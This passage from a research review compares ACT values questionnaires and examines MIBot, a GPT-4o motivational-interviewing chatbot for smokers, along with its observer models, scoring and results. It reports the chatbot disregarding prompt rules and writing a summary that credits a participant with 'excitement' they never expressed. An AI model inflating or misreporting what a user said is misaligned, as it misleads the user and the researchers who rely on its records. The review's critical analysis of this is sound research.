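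Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the composite. Wilson and colleagues describe the mean of the products in their first study, but in their second they mention averaging the consistency ratings only for the areas people rated as most important. Others add up the products without dividing by ten. Song and colleagues recommend the mean of the products but report an average composite of 136.8, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. That figure is almost exactly the sum of their average importance score (70.4) and average consistency score (66.5). Anyone comparing composites from different studies should therefore first check how each was calculated.

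Importance ratings can also change during therapy, which makes values harder to record. Wilson and colleagues have seen clients rate their values as highly important at the start of treatment, lower as they notice how little they live by them, and higher again as they improve. The clients may have valued the same things throughout, but played some of them down when it hurt to admit neglecting them. An elicitor who interviewed them only once, in the middle of treatment, would have recorded the low ratings.

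### The Bull's-Eye Values Survey

The Bull's-Eye Values Survey has people say what they value about parenting or work, which the VLQ never does. According to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *Bull's Eye Values Survey (BEVS)*, Tobias Lundgren and JoAnne Dahl developed it at the University of Uppsala and used it in research on ACT for epileptic seizures. In the University of Washington's *The Bull's Eye Exercise*, a worksheet based on the survey, people write down their values in work or education, leisure, relationships, and personal growth or health. They then mark on a dartboard how fully they are living each value, note what gets in the way, and write an action plan.

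*Development of the Valuing Questionnaire (VQ)* (Smout, Davies and colleagues, 2014) describes how the board's seven rings are scored, from 7 points for a mark in the centre to 1 for a mark in the outermost ring. The four marks add up to a "values attainment" score between 4 and 28. This score was reasonably stable on retesting and correlated with greater life satisfaction, but it was only weakly related to depression, anxiety and psychological inflexibility.

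If Ray writes "being there when my daughter looks up" and marks the second ring from the outside, his therapist learns what he values and how far he thinks he falls short of it. But his score of 2 depends on how demanding a standard he set himself. Another father might write "providing for my kids", mark the centre, and score 7, even though he sees his children less than Ray does. The written answers are therefore more useful to an elicitor than the total score, but the validation studies concern the total.

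### The Valuing Questionnaire

Smout and colleagues had a different complaint about instruments that divide life into areas. Values help people decide how to split their limited time among these areas, but someone who rates each area separately never has to make that decision. It is also hard to say whether a person who gives everything to parenting is living by her values more or less than one who gives moderate attention to parenting and work.

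In the Valuing Questionnaire (VQ), people rate ten statements about the past week from 0 ("not at all true") to 6 ("completely true"). They don't rate areas of life separately. Five statements make up a Progress scale, including "I made progress in the areas of my life I care most about". The other five make up an Obstruction scale and describe experiences such as running on autopilot or giving up easily. Scores on each scale range from 0 to 30.

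To write the questionnaire, the researchers turned sentences about values in ACT textbooks into items, and eight people who had written ACT manuals rated how well each item represented valued living. After rewriting some items and removing others, the researchers gave the remaining 70 items to 630 Australian students and used the answers to choose the final ten. The two scales, Progress and Obstruction, each had an alpha of 0.87 among the students and about 0.8 among 285 people attending an anxiety and depression clinic for the first time. The clinic patients averaged 12.8 on Progress, compared with 17.2 for the students, and 18.9 on Obstruction, compared with 12.1, so the scores distinguish the two groups quite well.

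They also correlate strongly with mood. Progress had a correlation of 0.70 with positive feelings, and Obstruction had the same correlation with depression. Smout and colleagues tested whether the VQ could predict well-being after accounting for mood, psychological inflexibility and VLQ scores. It usually could, but it explained at most a further 9 per cent of the variation between people, and nothing further for autonomy. The link with depression may exist because depressed people do less of what they value, or because they forget what they have done.

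These ten answers can help a therapist judge whether a client is doing better this month, but not find out what the client cares about. A high Progress score from Ray would show that he thought he had moved towards something important to him, which might be fatherhood, solitude or something else.

### Schwartz's circle and the PVQ-RR

The PVQ-RR, a 57-item questionnaire by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, comes from a separate line of research. Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people across many situations and vary in importance. This definition is broader than the one used in ACT and includes a wish for wealth.

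Schwartz's original theory, from 1992, had ten values. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, divides them more finely into 19. Schwartz arranges these in a circle, in this order: independence of thought, independence of action, stimulation, pleasure, achievement, power over people, power through wealth, public image, personal security, security of society, tradition, obedience to rules, avoiding upset to others, humility, dependability, caring for those close to one, concern for justice, protection of nature, and tolerance.

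A value's position on the circle shows which others it tends to support or oppose. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so one action can often serve both. For example, people who want excitement will usually find it easier to get if they also want to make their own decisions. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The pursuit of achievement and power competes with concern for other people's welfare, and independence and novelty compete with security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz regards the circle as continuous, like a colour spectrum, so he could divide it into 10 values and later into 19 without contradicting himself.

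Each item is a short portrait of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to form his own opinions. Respondents rate how much the person resembles them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Each value has three portraits, and its raw score is the mean of their ratings.

Schwartz then centres the scores by subtracting the person's average rating across all 57 items. Suppose Ray gives each of the three portraits of caring a 5, and his average across the questionnaire is 3.8. His centred score for caring is 5 − 3.8 = +1.2. His sister Nina also gives all three a 5, but her average is 5.2, so her centred score is −0.2. Caring is therefore one of Ray's priorities but slightly below average among Nina's values. Schwartz prefers centred scores because people mostly act on values when two of them conflict, and the relative importance of each value then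 matters more than how strongly the person endorses them all.

Centring also solves the VLQ's problem of people who give everything a 10, since anyone who gave every portrait a 6 would have a centred score of zero for every value. But the 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so a change in one affects all the others. If Ray raised his three ratings for caring by a point each and changed nothing else, his overall average would rise by about 0.05. His centred score for caring would therefore rise by about 0.95, and each of the other 18 would drop by about 0.05. Centred scores also can't show whether Nina cares strongly about everything or just tends to choose high ratings.

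Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, examined answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The PVQ-RR measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of the groups and two others in most of them, which is a good result with only three items per value. No ACT measure discussed here has been tested on a similar scale. AI researchers have used the PVQ-RR to check a language model's guesses about people's values and to look for shifts in those values after a chatbot conversation.

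However, the PVQ-RR does not measure conduct. A man who never visits his parents can sincerely see himself in a portrait of a caring person. The questionnaire's fixed list of values would also be too coarse for Ray. His ratings could show that caring for people close to him is a high priority, but not that he wants to be on the touchline on Saturdays. No single segment of the circle corresponds to his ten minutes of quiet.

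### Whether the value is the person's own

ACT counts only freely chosen values, so its measures should detect a value that someone holds to please a parent or avoid guilt. Smout and colleagues tried to include this in the VQ. Their 70 candidate items covered choosing values freely, without regard to social expectations, and they hoped to make this a separate scale. But the items about free choice did not group with the others. Students seemed to read them as expressing disregard for other people's opinions or needs, which someone who values kindness is unlikely to agree with. One item about spending a lot of time trying to please other people fit the Obstruction scale in the first analysis, but it is not among the final ten items.

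The failure left a gap that showed in the results, where Progress scores correlated only moderately (0.36) with a measure of autonomy, the tendency to think for oneself and resist social pressure. Smout and colleagues concede that the VQ may not distinguish well between people making progress with their own values and people doing well in ways society approves of.

The Personal Values Questionnaire, by the psychologist Joseph Ciarrochi and colleagues and unrelated to Schwartz's, asks about values more directly. People write a short statement of their values in each of nine areas of life. They then rate how important each value is, how successfully they live by it, and how far they hold it for various reasons, such as winning others' approval or avoiding unwanted emotions. In a study of people with cancer, those who held values out of guilt or shame had lower well-being.

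This is the best attempt among the ACT measures, but it relies on people to recognise and admit their own motives. A woman who became a doctor to satisfy her father may have believed for thirty years that medicine was her own idea. If she also wants the researcher's approval, she has a reason to deny wanting anybody's. The finding about guilt and shame shows that people's reasons for holding a value are related to how they feel, but it doesn't establish that the questionnaire can tell borrowed values from genuine ones.

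Song and colleagues suggest looking for the same thing in VLQ ratings by subtracting consistency from importance. Ray's gap for parenting is 9 − 3 = 6, so a therapist would know he needs help there. His gap for spirituality is 3 − 9 = −6. Song and colleagues read a negative gap as a possible sign that a person is complying with outside demands. That may be why Ray goes to church on Sundays, or he may just like the drive with his mother and have put it under the wrong heading. A therapist can't tell which from the number alone, but it is a good reason to ask him.

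| Instrument | What the person values | How far they live by it | Whether the value is their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values card sort | Chosen and ranked from a pack of cards | Only through the counsellor's questions | Only through the counsellor's questions |
| VLQ | Importance of ten areas of life | Rated for the past week | Hinted at by a negative gap |
| Bull's-Eye | Written by the person for four areas | Marked on a dartboard | Not covered |
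| VQ | Not covered | Progress and Obstruction scales | Tried and abandoned |
| Personal Values Questionnaire | Written by the person for nine areas | Rated for each value | Rated motives, including approval |
| PVQ-RR | Relative importance of 19 values | Not covered | Not covered |

### What the reviews of ACT measures found

*A systematic review of values measures in acceptance and commitment therapy research* (Reilly, Ritzert and colleagues, 2019) found 65 eligible articles and eight validated scales. It compared the scales on item content, internal consistency and how well they related to other measures. The strongest were the VQ, the Engaged Living Scale and the Valued Living Scale. Another review from the same year covered 17 instruments and rated the VLQ and the Bull's-Eye more highly, placing both in its top six along with the VQ.

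*Psychometric properties of the Valuing Questionnaire in a Spaniard sample* (Ruiz, Odriozola-González and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes the VQ as one of the most robust measures of valued living. Song and colleagues dismiss the VQ for lack of evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the reviews. They object to the VLQ because people can give themselves full marks, but this is also true of the VQ.

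The reviewers were judging how well the scales measure valued living as ACT defines it. The VQ's high ranking is no reason to use it for value elicitation, because it does not record any of a person's values. Reilly and colleagues also called for testing the measures in randomised trials and with a wider range of people. Researchers have been slow to use them in trials. Smout and colleagues found no dedicated measure of valued living in more than 60 randomised trials of ACT. Han and Kim pooled only nine of the 34 trials of internet-based ACT they reviewed, and the small gain had disappeared in the seven trials with later follow-up.

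### Whether choices fit the stated values

All these instruments depend on what people report about themselves. Researchers who develop decision aids for patients can partly check these reports by seeing whether a person's choice fits his stated values. For example, a man with slow-growing prostate cancer might rate the importance of removing the tumour and of avoiding incontinence. If he rates avoiding incontinence much higher and then chooses surgery, the researchers count his choice as incongruent with his values.

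*Clarifying Values* (2021), a meta-analysis by Holly Witteman and colleagues, pooled 43 randomised trials of exercises that help patients work out what matters to them in a medical decision. Among patients who did an exercise, about 4 fewer in every 100 made a choice that conflicted with their stated values than among patients who had no exercise or were only encouraged to think about their values (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 6). The exercises also reduced decisional conflict, which means feeling uncertain and uncomfortable about a decision, by 0.20 standard deviations.

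These effects are small, but they come from randomised comparisons, which the research on ACT values measures mostly lacks. The best fit between values and choices came from multicriteria decision analysis, in which patients weight the features of each option and a formula calculates which option suits them best. That advantage is open to doubt, because a patient who has just seen the formula rank monitoring above surgery may choose monitoring to be consistent. People can also achieve a good fit by deciding first and then adjusting their ratings to match.

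An elicitor could check a record of someone's values the same way, by asking whether it predicts what the person later chooses. This would work best for a single decision the person has had time to consider, such as whether to have an operation. With habits, a mismatch is harder to interpret. If Ray ranks fatherhood above everything else and is still smoking next season, the record may overstate how much being a father matters to him, or it may be accurate and he may still smoke because he is addicted to nicotine.

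## MIBot, a motivational-interviewing chatbot for smokers

Researchers can compare an interview about values with questionnaires and later choices. Developers of counselling chatbots have mostly tested instead whether the chatbot follows the counselling method and whether its users become readier to change. MIBot was built by engineers at the University of Toronto with clinicians from the city's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health. Its developers have published their prompts, transcripts and results, so we can judge how much these tests show.

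MIBot talks to ambivalent smokers and tries to bring them closer to a decision to quit. Its developers began in 2018 with a fully scripted chatbot. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes version 6.3A, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o writes every reply. The developers tested this version in November 2024.

### The prompt and the simulated smokers

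The MIBot team's first prompt was only a few lines long. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a skilled MI counsellor helping smokers with their ambivalence, and otherwise relied on the model's existing knowledge of MI. They tested the prompt on a researcher pretending to be a smoker and on a second copy of GPT-4o, playing a smoker who works sixty hours a week, has missed another promotion, and is tired of hearing from his wife and doctor that he should quit. The prompt for this simulated smoker made cigarettes the only thing he looked forward to, encouraged him to disagree with the counsellor, and forbade him to admit to being an AI because "it will break their heart".

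Engineers and clinicians read the transcripts together, revised the prompt and tried again until they were informally satisfied. The early chatbot wrote too much and used difficult words. It made assumptions about how much the client smoked, brought up smoking before building rapport, and tended to start planning too soon. The final prompt instructs the chatbot to keep replies short and simple, open in a friendly way, give no advice without permission, and delay planning until the client shows signs of readiness, such as more change talk and less sustain talk.

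GPT-4o did not follow all of these instructions. The prompt bans the phrase "It sounds like" and tells the counsellor not to talk more than the client. In Ali and colleagues' sample conversation, a participant types a few words at a time and the chatbot answers in paragraphs, one of which begins "It sounds like". The participant was also very different from the simulated smoker, who had a long list of grievances. Practice on a talkative, resistant client can expose a chatbot that lectures or rushes, but it prepares the chatbot poorly for someone who says very little.

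### The observers

Three more copies of GPT-4o monitor the conversation. One, the moderator, checks the chatbot's latest reply for potential harm, and if it finds any, the system generates a replacement and checks that too. No reply in the study took more than four attempts. The second looks for clients who are deliberately steering the conversation off topic, so that the researchers can remove them from the data. The third detects when either side moves to end the conversation. The chatbot then summarises the conversation and asks whether the client would like to continue.

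The moderator's prompt counts as harmful any reply that explicitly validates the client's present behaviour and encourages him to carry on. Neutral reflections and exploratory questions are exempt. If Ray, the invented smoker, told MIBot about his ten minutes of quiet, the chatbot could reflect that this was the only peace he got all shift. But the moderator would probably reject a reply saying that the smoke break was good for him and worth keeping. This rule is sensible in a stop-smoking service, but someone who wanted to learn what Ray cares about would have to rewrite it, because it would let the chatbot agree with him about his daughter but not about the quiet.

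### How researchers score a counsellor

Ali and colleagues also wanted to measure MIBot's treatment fidelity, which is how closely a counsellor follows the method they claim to use. Researchers commonly use one of two coding schemes for this. In the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), a coder labels every utterance by the counsellor and the client. Affirmations, reflections, open questions and advice given with permission are consistent with MI. Warnings, orders, confrontation and unrequested advice are inconsistent with it. The coder labels the client's utterances as change talk, sustain talk or neutral.

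The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) assesses only the counsellor. Coders count particular behaviours and rate the whole conversation on four qualities, each out of five. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the technical score is the mean of the ratings for cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk, and the relational score is the mean of the ratings for partnership and empathy. A counsellor who gets 5 for cultivating change talk and 3 for softening sustain talk therefore has a technical score of 4, which is the threshold for good competence in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026). An interviewer who practised equipoise would lose marks on the technical score because she would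 encourage both kinds of talk equally.

Two of the MISC measures are simple to calculate. Suppose Ray makes 9 statements in favour of quitting, 6 in favour of smoking and 20 that are neutral. His percentage of change talk leaves out the neutral ones:

9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 60 per cent

If his counsellor makes 13 reflections and asks 10 questions, her ratio of reflections to questions is 1.3. Coders regard a ratio between 1 and 2 as a sign of proficiency. MIBot's averages in the study were 59 per cent and 1.3, almost identical to these invented figures.

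Coding by hand is slow, so the team built AutoMISC, another set of GPT-4o prompts. One prompt splits each turn into separate thoughts, and others label them, using up to five turns as context. To check the labels, two MI clinicians and two engineering students without MI training coded ten transcripts containing 821 utterances. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.68 for the counsellor's utterances and 0.67 for the clients'.

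Those figures describe the whole group of raters. When Ali and colleagues compared AutoMISC with each clinician separately, using the two-rater version of kappa, agreement was 0.63 and 0.58 on the counsellor's utterances and 0.63 and 0.69 on the clients'. This is adequate for averages over a hundred conversations but too rough for relying on the label of any one remark. GPT-4o also wrote the replies it was labelling, so the same error about MI could affect both the counselling and the labels.

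### The study of 106 smokers

Ali and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. They kept 106 of the 159 people, mainly those who rated their confidence in quitting at 5 or below out of 10. They also kept people who were more confident but thought quitting much less important, since this mismatch suggested ambivalence.

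Participants typically talked to MIBot for about 19 minutes. Before the conversation, immediately after it and a week later, they used three scales called readiness rulers to rate, from 0 to 10, how important quitting was to them, how confident they were that they would succeed, and how ready they were to start right away. The researchers chose confidence as their main outcome because earlier studies had found it the best predictor of quitting.

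Participants' average confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 to 4.6 straight after the conversation and was still 4.5 a week later. It went up for about 60 per cent of participants, stayed the same for 28 per cent and fell for the rest. The importance they placed on quitting rose by 0.5 over the week. Their readiness to start quitting rose by 0.3, which was not statistically significant.

AutoMISC labelled 98 per cent of the chatbot's codable utterances as consistent with MI. When Ali and colleagues ran it on a public collection of human counselling transcripts, the figure was 92 per cent for the good examples and 48 per cent for the bad ones. Clients in the good examples produced 53 per cent change talk, slightly less than MIBot's participants. These transcripts are mostly demonstrations from websites and cover drinking and other habits as well as smoking, so they show only roughly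 how MIBot would compare with a counsellor in a clinic. The researchers also counted every question as consistent with MI, while the official formula counts only open ones. They expect this to make little difference, because neither MIBot nor good counsellors ask many closed questions.

Participants rated the chatbot's empathy on the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale, which has ten questions and a maximum score of 50. MIBot averaged 42, while nurses in an earlier study averaged 46. Full marks came from 11 per cent of MIBot's users and 48 per cent of the nurses' patients. MIBot scored lowest on helping participants make a plan, even though it had detailed instructions about planning. It also scored poorly on showing interest in the participant "as a whole person", which matters more for anyone hoping to use a similar chatbot to learn about people's values.

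### How much of the rise the chatbot caused

The study had no control group, so it cannot show what would have happened to these smokers without MIBot. Participants received £5.50 for the session and £1 for the follow-up survey, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given the answers they thought would get them paid. After twenty minutes with a chatbot designed to encourage quitting, participants could also guess how their ratings on the ruler were expected to change.

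Selecting participants creates a separate problem, regression to the mean. Suppose Ray's confidence is usually around 5 but varies from day to day. If he signs up on a bad morning and answers 3, he gets into the study, and a week later he will probably answer closer to 5 with or without a chatbot. The researchers will probably turn him away if he signs up on a good morning and answers 7, so the average won't include his later fall.

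Results for the previous version, MIBot v5.2, suggest how large this effect is. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used essentially the same filter and reported an average gain in confidence of 1.3 points among the 100 smokers it kept. *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same experiment with the other 43 people included, and the average gain dropped to 0.86. The 43, who started above 7, must therefore have barely changed or fallen slightly on average.

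In the unfiltered group, people who answered on a bad day and those who answered on a good day should roughly cancel out, so 0.86 is the safer estimate. If so, about a third of the 1.3 came from the filter. The same proportion would reduce the gain for v6.3A from 1.7 to about 1.1. But this correction may be too large, since people who start above 7 have little room to improve, and a counselling chatbot may really do more for people who doubt themselves.

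Even the corrected gain might have little to do with the counselling. Brown and colleagues also tested v4.7, which asked five questions and answered each reply with "Thank you". Its users gained 1.0 point of confidence.

| Version | Tested | How it responded | Participants | Confidence | Importance | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.7 | July–August 2022 | "Thank you" after each answer | 52 | +1.0 | +0.3 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
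| v5.2 | November 2022 | Generated reflections between scripted questions | 100 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| v6.3A | November 2024 | Generated every reply | 106 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |

The gain in confidence grew with each version, but about 60 per cent of people became more confident with all three. The newest version did no better than v5.2 on importance or readiness. Different people used each version at different times, so the growth from 1.0 to 1.7 may partly reflect who signed up. The gains with v5.2 did not lead to more attempts to quit. In the week before talking to it, 40 of the 100 participants had gone at least 24 hours without smoking in an attempt to quit, and 38 did so in the week after.

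The questions may account for most of the increase in confidence by getting people to think about a habit they usually ignore. Confidence might also have risen anyway, since the participants had volunteered for a study about quitting. Without a control group, the figures for "Thank you" are consistent with both explanations.

### What the hybrid version asked

MIBot v5.2 asked everyone the same main questions. It began with what they liked most about smoking and what else they liked, then asked what they disliked, what they would change, what the change would look like and what steps they needed to take. The first questions follow an MI technique called the running head start, in which the counsellor hears the case for the habit before the case against it. Between questions, the chatbot responded to the answer using GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model that the team had trained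 on examples of good reflections.

The reflections were less reliable than the questions. Under a strict marking scheme, only 55 per cent of the generator's reflections were consistent with MI, so the team added a second model to filter out bad ones. The most common error was misstating what the user clearly meant, for example by implying that someone who wanted to quit wanted to carry on smoking. The chatbot usually asked whether the reflection made sense, but if the user objected, it only thanked them for helping it improve.

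The scripted questions still have an advantage for learning about values, because they would have given Ray a chance to mention his ten minutes of quiet before anything else. The generative version has no such fixed question, so GPT-4o might ask what he gets from smoking or go straight to what life would be like without it, as it did in the sample conversation. An interviewing chatbot could combine the two, using a script to guarantee certain questions and a newer model to follow up on the answers.

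Participants gave v6.3A a score of 42 on the CARE empathy scale, compared with 36 for v5.2. Zhu and colleagues show why comparing scores from different years is risky. When they tested v5.2 again in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, a new group gave the unchanged chatbot lower empathy scores. Users may have come to expect more from chatbots. If so, the six-point improvement may understate how much better the newer version is, although the two groups also differed in other ways, such as age.

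### Comparisons with other styles of counselling

Comparing MI with another style can test whether the method itself makes a difference. A 2022 study by He and colleagues made this comparison with 153 smokers. According to *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2024), one chatbot used MI and the other was neutral and affirming, but both asked evocative questions and used prewritten reflections. Brown and colleagues report that motivation to quit rose significantly with both chatbots, and that the two did not differ significantly in engagement, empathy or the user's sense of working together with the chatbot. As with the "Thank you" version of MIBot, a chatbot with less MI produced much of the same benefit. But the two chatbots in this study had so much in common that the experiment was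 a weak test of MI.

He, Basar and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, compared MI with confrontational counselling over more than one session. Their MI chatbot asked permission before telling participants how many people their age smoked, and it ended the first session by summarising their own thoughts about quitting. This comparison can show whether MI works better than confrontation, but it can't show how either compares with no chatbot, because the study had no such group.

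A chatbot's reflection can add to the values a person has expressed. When a participant worried that smoking was colouring their teeth, the chatbot replied, "You want to look and smell good". The chatbot added the part about smell. It may have guessed correctly, but an elicitor who recorded the reply as the participant's values would partly be recording the chatbot's idea.

More recent studies have not supplied the evidence that MIBot lacks. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, added a chatbot to a quit-smoking messaging programme and followed 23 people for four weeks to find out whether the service was feasible and acceptable. A pilot of that size could not establish much about quitting. Larger controlled trials are feasible, however. Ho, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Instant messaging-delivered brief motivational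 interviewing for noncommunicable disease patients*, randomly assigned 728 smokers with no intention of quitting to an intervention or a control group and measured abstinence. The intervention group received a short MI session in person, then six months of brief MI by instant message. The trial did not test a chatbot like MIBot, but its design would suit one. Ali and colleagues plan their own randomised trial, comparing one session of MIBot with a simpler digital intervention.

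### Language models and human therapists

Studies published in 2026 tested further whether language models can imitate MI. Jha and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 96 written counselling scenarios, then tried the best three on transcripts of 34 real sessions with patients in India. At each of the therapist's turns, a model wrote the next remark. Before the model's next turn, the researchers replaced its remark with what the human therapist and the patient had actually said. Two coders then scored the therapist's side with MITI.

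In the real sessions, the models did better than the addiction psychiatrist on most of the fidelity measures. They made at least 2.8 reflections per question, while the psychiatrist made 1.2. About 96 per cent of the models' reflections were complex, meaning that they added something to what the patient had said, compared with 39 per cent of the psychiatrist's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts. In a separate test with the written scenarios, two other psychiatrists tried to tell the models' remarks from a colleague's and were right 56 per cent of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the transcripts came from models, so they could have expected to score 67 per cent by answering "model" every time.

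The comparison favours the models in several ways. The psychiatrist had to keep a live conversation going, often with remarks of only a few words, while the models' median replies ran from 27 to 46 words. When the psychiatrist had time to write ideal replies for the scenarios, the results were much closer. One of the coders had written those replies and might have recognised them, even though the transcripts concealed the therapist's identity. Most importantly, the patients never answered the models, so although Jha and colleagues could show that the models guessed at patients' meaning almost constantly, they could not show how often a patient would have corrected them.

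Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, used a similar method with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They compared its suggestions with 3,706 therapist remarks from the better sessions in the collection Ali and colleagues used. The wording and meaning overlapped little, with an average similarity of 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an automated judge rated the suggestions 0.72 out of 1 for fitting the context. Where the two differed most, therapists tended to clarify something or close the session, while the model offered more empathy and reflection. Resemblance to one therapist's next remark is a poor measure of skill, since another good therapist might have said something else. Still, the therapists' habit of stopping to clarify would be useful in a value elicitor.

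Hu and colleagues trained three small Chinese-language models on 2,000 counselling conversations that GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of MI, then tested them by role-playing clients. The models came close to real MI sessions on the overall ratings, but made fewer complex reflections and fewer reflections per question. These results are hard to compare with Jha's because the models, languages and tasks all differed. A model that scores well at writing the next line of someone else's session may not do as well at running a whole conversation.

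*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most revealing result for value elicitation. Its chatbot, Aimi, uses Meta's Llama 3.3 and a chain of prompts that takes the client through the stages of MI. Eighteen adults each had three text conversations about exercise, one each with Aimi, a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot. An MI expert found a median of 91 per cent change talk with Aimi, 73 per cent with the coach and 67 per cent with the scripted chatbot.

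But the researchers had asked all eighteen to pretend to be physically inactive, and twelve of them already met the guidelines for exercise. Most were therefore giving reasons for a change they didn't need to make. Aimi may well have been better at prompting such reasons, though this was a small study with a single coder. Still, the participants' 91 per cent shows that people can produce a lot of change talk without expressing any motive of their own. They may only have recognised what sort of conversation it was and played along, as a paid smoker talking to MIBot could also do.

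### Why a faithful counsellor may still miss a client's values

MISC sorts what a client says by whether it leans for or against change. If Ray says that smoking gives him ten minutes of quiet, or that he has tried to quit before and failed, the coder records sustain talk. If he says that he wants his daughter to see him on the touchline, or that he wants to save money, the coder records change talk. Two clients could therefore both score 60 per cent change talk with no values in common. The counsellor codes have a similar limit, because they count a reflection whether or not it fits the client.

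In the sample conversation from the MIBot study, the participant says that the thought of quitting is stressful and wonders what to do with their hands. The chatbot asks what they are curious about, and they mention the money they would save. Asked what they might buy, they answer "home decor". The chatbot asks whether they have been dreaming of anything specific, and they say no, just home decor in general. It keeps returning to the subject, and in its closing summary it says that the idea "brings excitement about transforming your living space", though the participant never mentioned excitement. It also describes walking, which they had suggested as a cure for boredom, as "a meaningful activity", and it leaves out their worry about their hands.

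This summary follows the rules of MI in that it is warm, contains no unwanted advice, and gives the client reasons to quit. It may even help, since a smoker who starts to look forward to a nicer living room has one more reason to save the money. But it is an unreliable record of what this person values, because the chatbot added the enthusiasm to the participant's two words.

The participant also had little chance to correct the summary. MIBot asked only whether they wanted to continue, not whether anything was missing, which SAMHSA recommends asking. An elicitor could easily add that question. Researchers could use the 106 published transcripts to count how many of the wishes in MIBot's summaries came from the participants, and how many first appeared in the chatbot's replies.

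## What training does to a language-model counsellor

MIBot's developers shaped its counselling by rewriting its prompt. Developers can also change the model itself through training, often by showing it pairs of replies and making the better one more likely. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested how this affects a model counsellor's replies when a client resists change, and found that training the model not to argue with clients also made it keep less firmly to the subject. An interviewer trained on users' ratings could change in the same way if users rate it lower for asking awkward questions.

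### Two opposite ways to fail

MI counsellors try to acknowledge sustain talk without arguing or dropping the subject of change. They call this rolling with resistance. A counsellor can fail by abandoning the subject to keep the client comfortable, or by confronting the client with arguments, warnings or advice they didn't ask for.

Chen and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 3 on two scales, both based on the MITI fidelity code. Goal persistence measures whether the reply keeps to the change the client came to discuss. A reply gets 0 for abandoning that change, 1 for drifting from it, 2 for staying on it, and 3 for also opening the way to a concrete next step. Relational attunement measures how well the reply responds to the client's position and respects his right to decide. A reply gets 0 for opposing him, 1 for sympathy so general that it misses his point, 2 for an accurate reflection,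 and 3 for reflecting his underlying feeling or respecting his freedom to choose.

A score of 2 or more counts as high, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose Ray says that his smoke break is the only peace he gets and that he isn't giving it up:

| Outcome | Goal persistence | Relational attunement | Invented reply to Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling with resistance | High | High | "Those ten minutes are yours, and so is the decision. If you ever did stop, what would you want to keep from them?" |
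| Giving way | Low | High | "It's the one time nobody wants anything from you, and it's your choice. Let's leave the smoking alone." |
| Confrontation | High | Low | "You can rest without a cigarette. You need to pick a quit date before that cough gets worse." |
| Collapse | Low | Low | "Work can be stressful for everyone. I hope tomorrow is easier." |

Goal persistence makes sense only if there is a change to pursue, and Chen and colleagues do not assume that their scales apply where a system, rather than the client, has set the goal. Someone interviewing people about their values would instead persist in asking what lies behind a first answer. If a participant opens with "Abortion is murder", an interviewer who gives way and just writes down the slogan, or who confronts the participant and starts a debate about abortion, does not find out what the participant cares about.

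### How the training works

The researchers used direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models on preferences. The model sees two replies to the same message, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁ ÷ q₁) − log(p₂ ÷ q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and rejected replies, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the original model gave them. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger setting of β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour during training.

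At the start of training, the model is identical to the original, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41 when β is 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues mostly used. But the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it would also fall to 0.41 if training cut the rejected reply's probability to a quarter and left the preferred reply's unchanged. The model would then give the rejected reply less often, but what it said instead might be no better.

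The clients' remarks came from AnnoMI, a public corpus of 133 counselling demonstrations in which experts labelled what the therapist and client were doing. Chen and colleagues found 452 places where a client had just used sustain talk, and had models write the counsellor's next reply. They kept 142 of these contexts, on separate topics, for the final test. The training sets drew on the same preferred replies and differed only in the kind of failure in the rejected replies, so the researchers could attribute any difference in results to the rejected replies.

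The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 2025. Using deliberately bad replies as the rejected examples had no effect on Qwen3, which already avoided such replies. Its behaviour changed only when the rejected examples included its own failures.

### Less confrontation and less persistence

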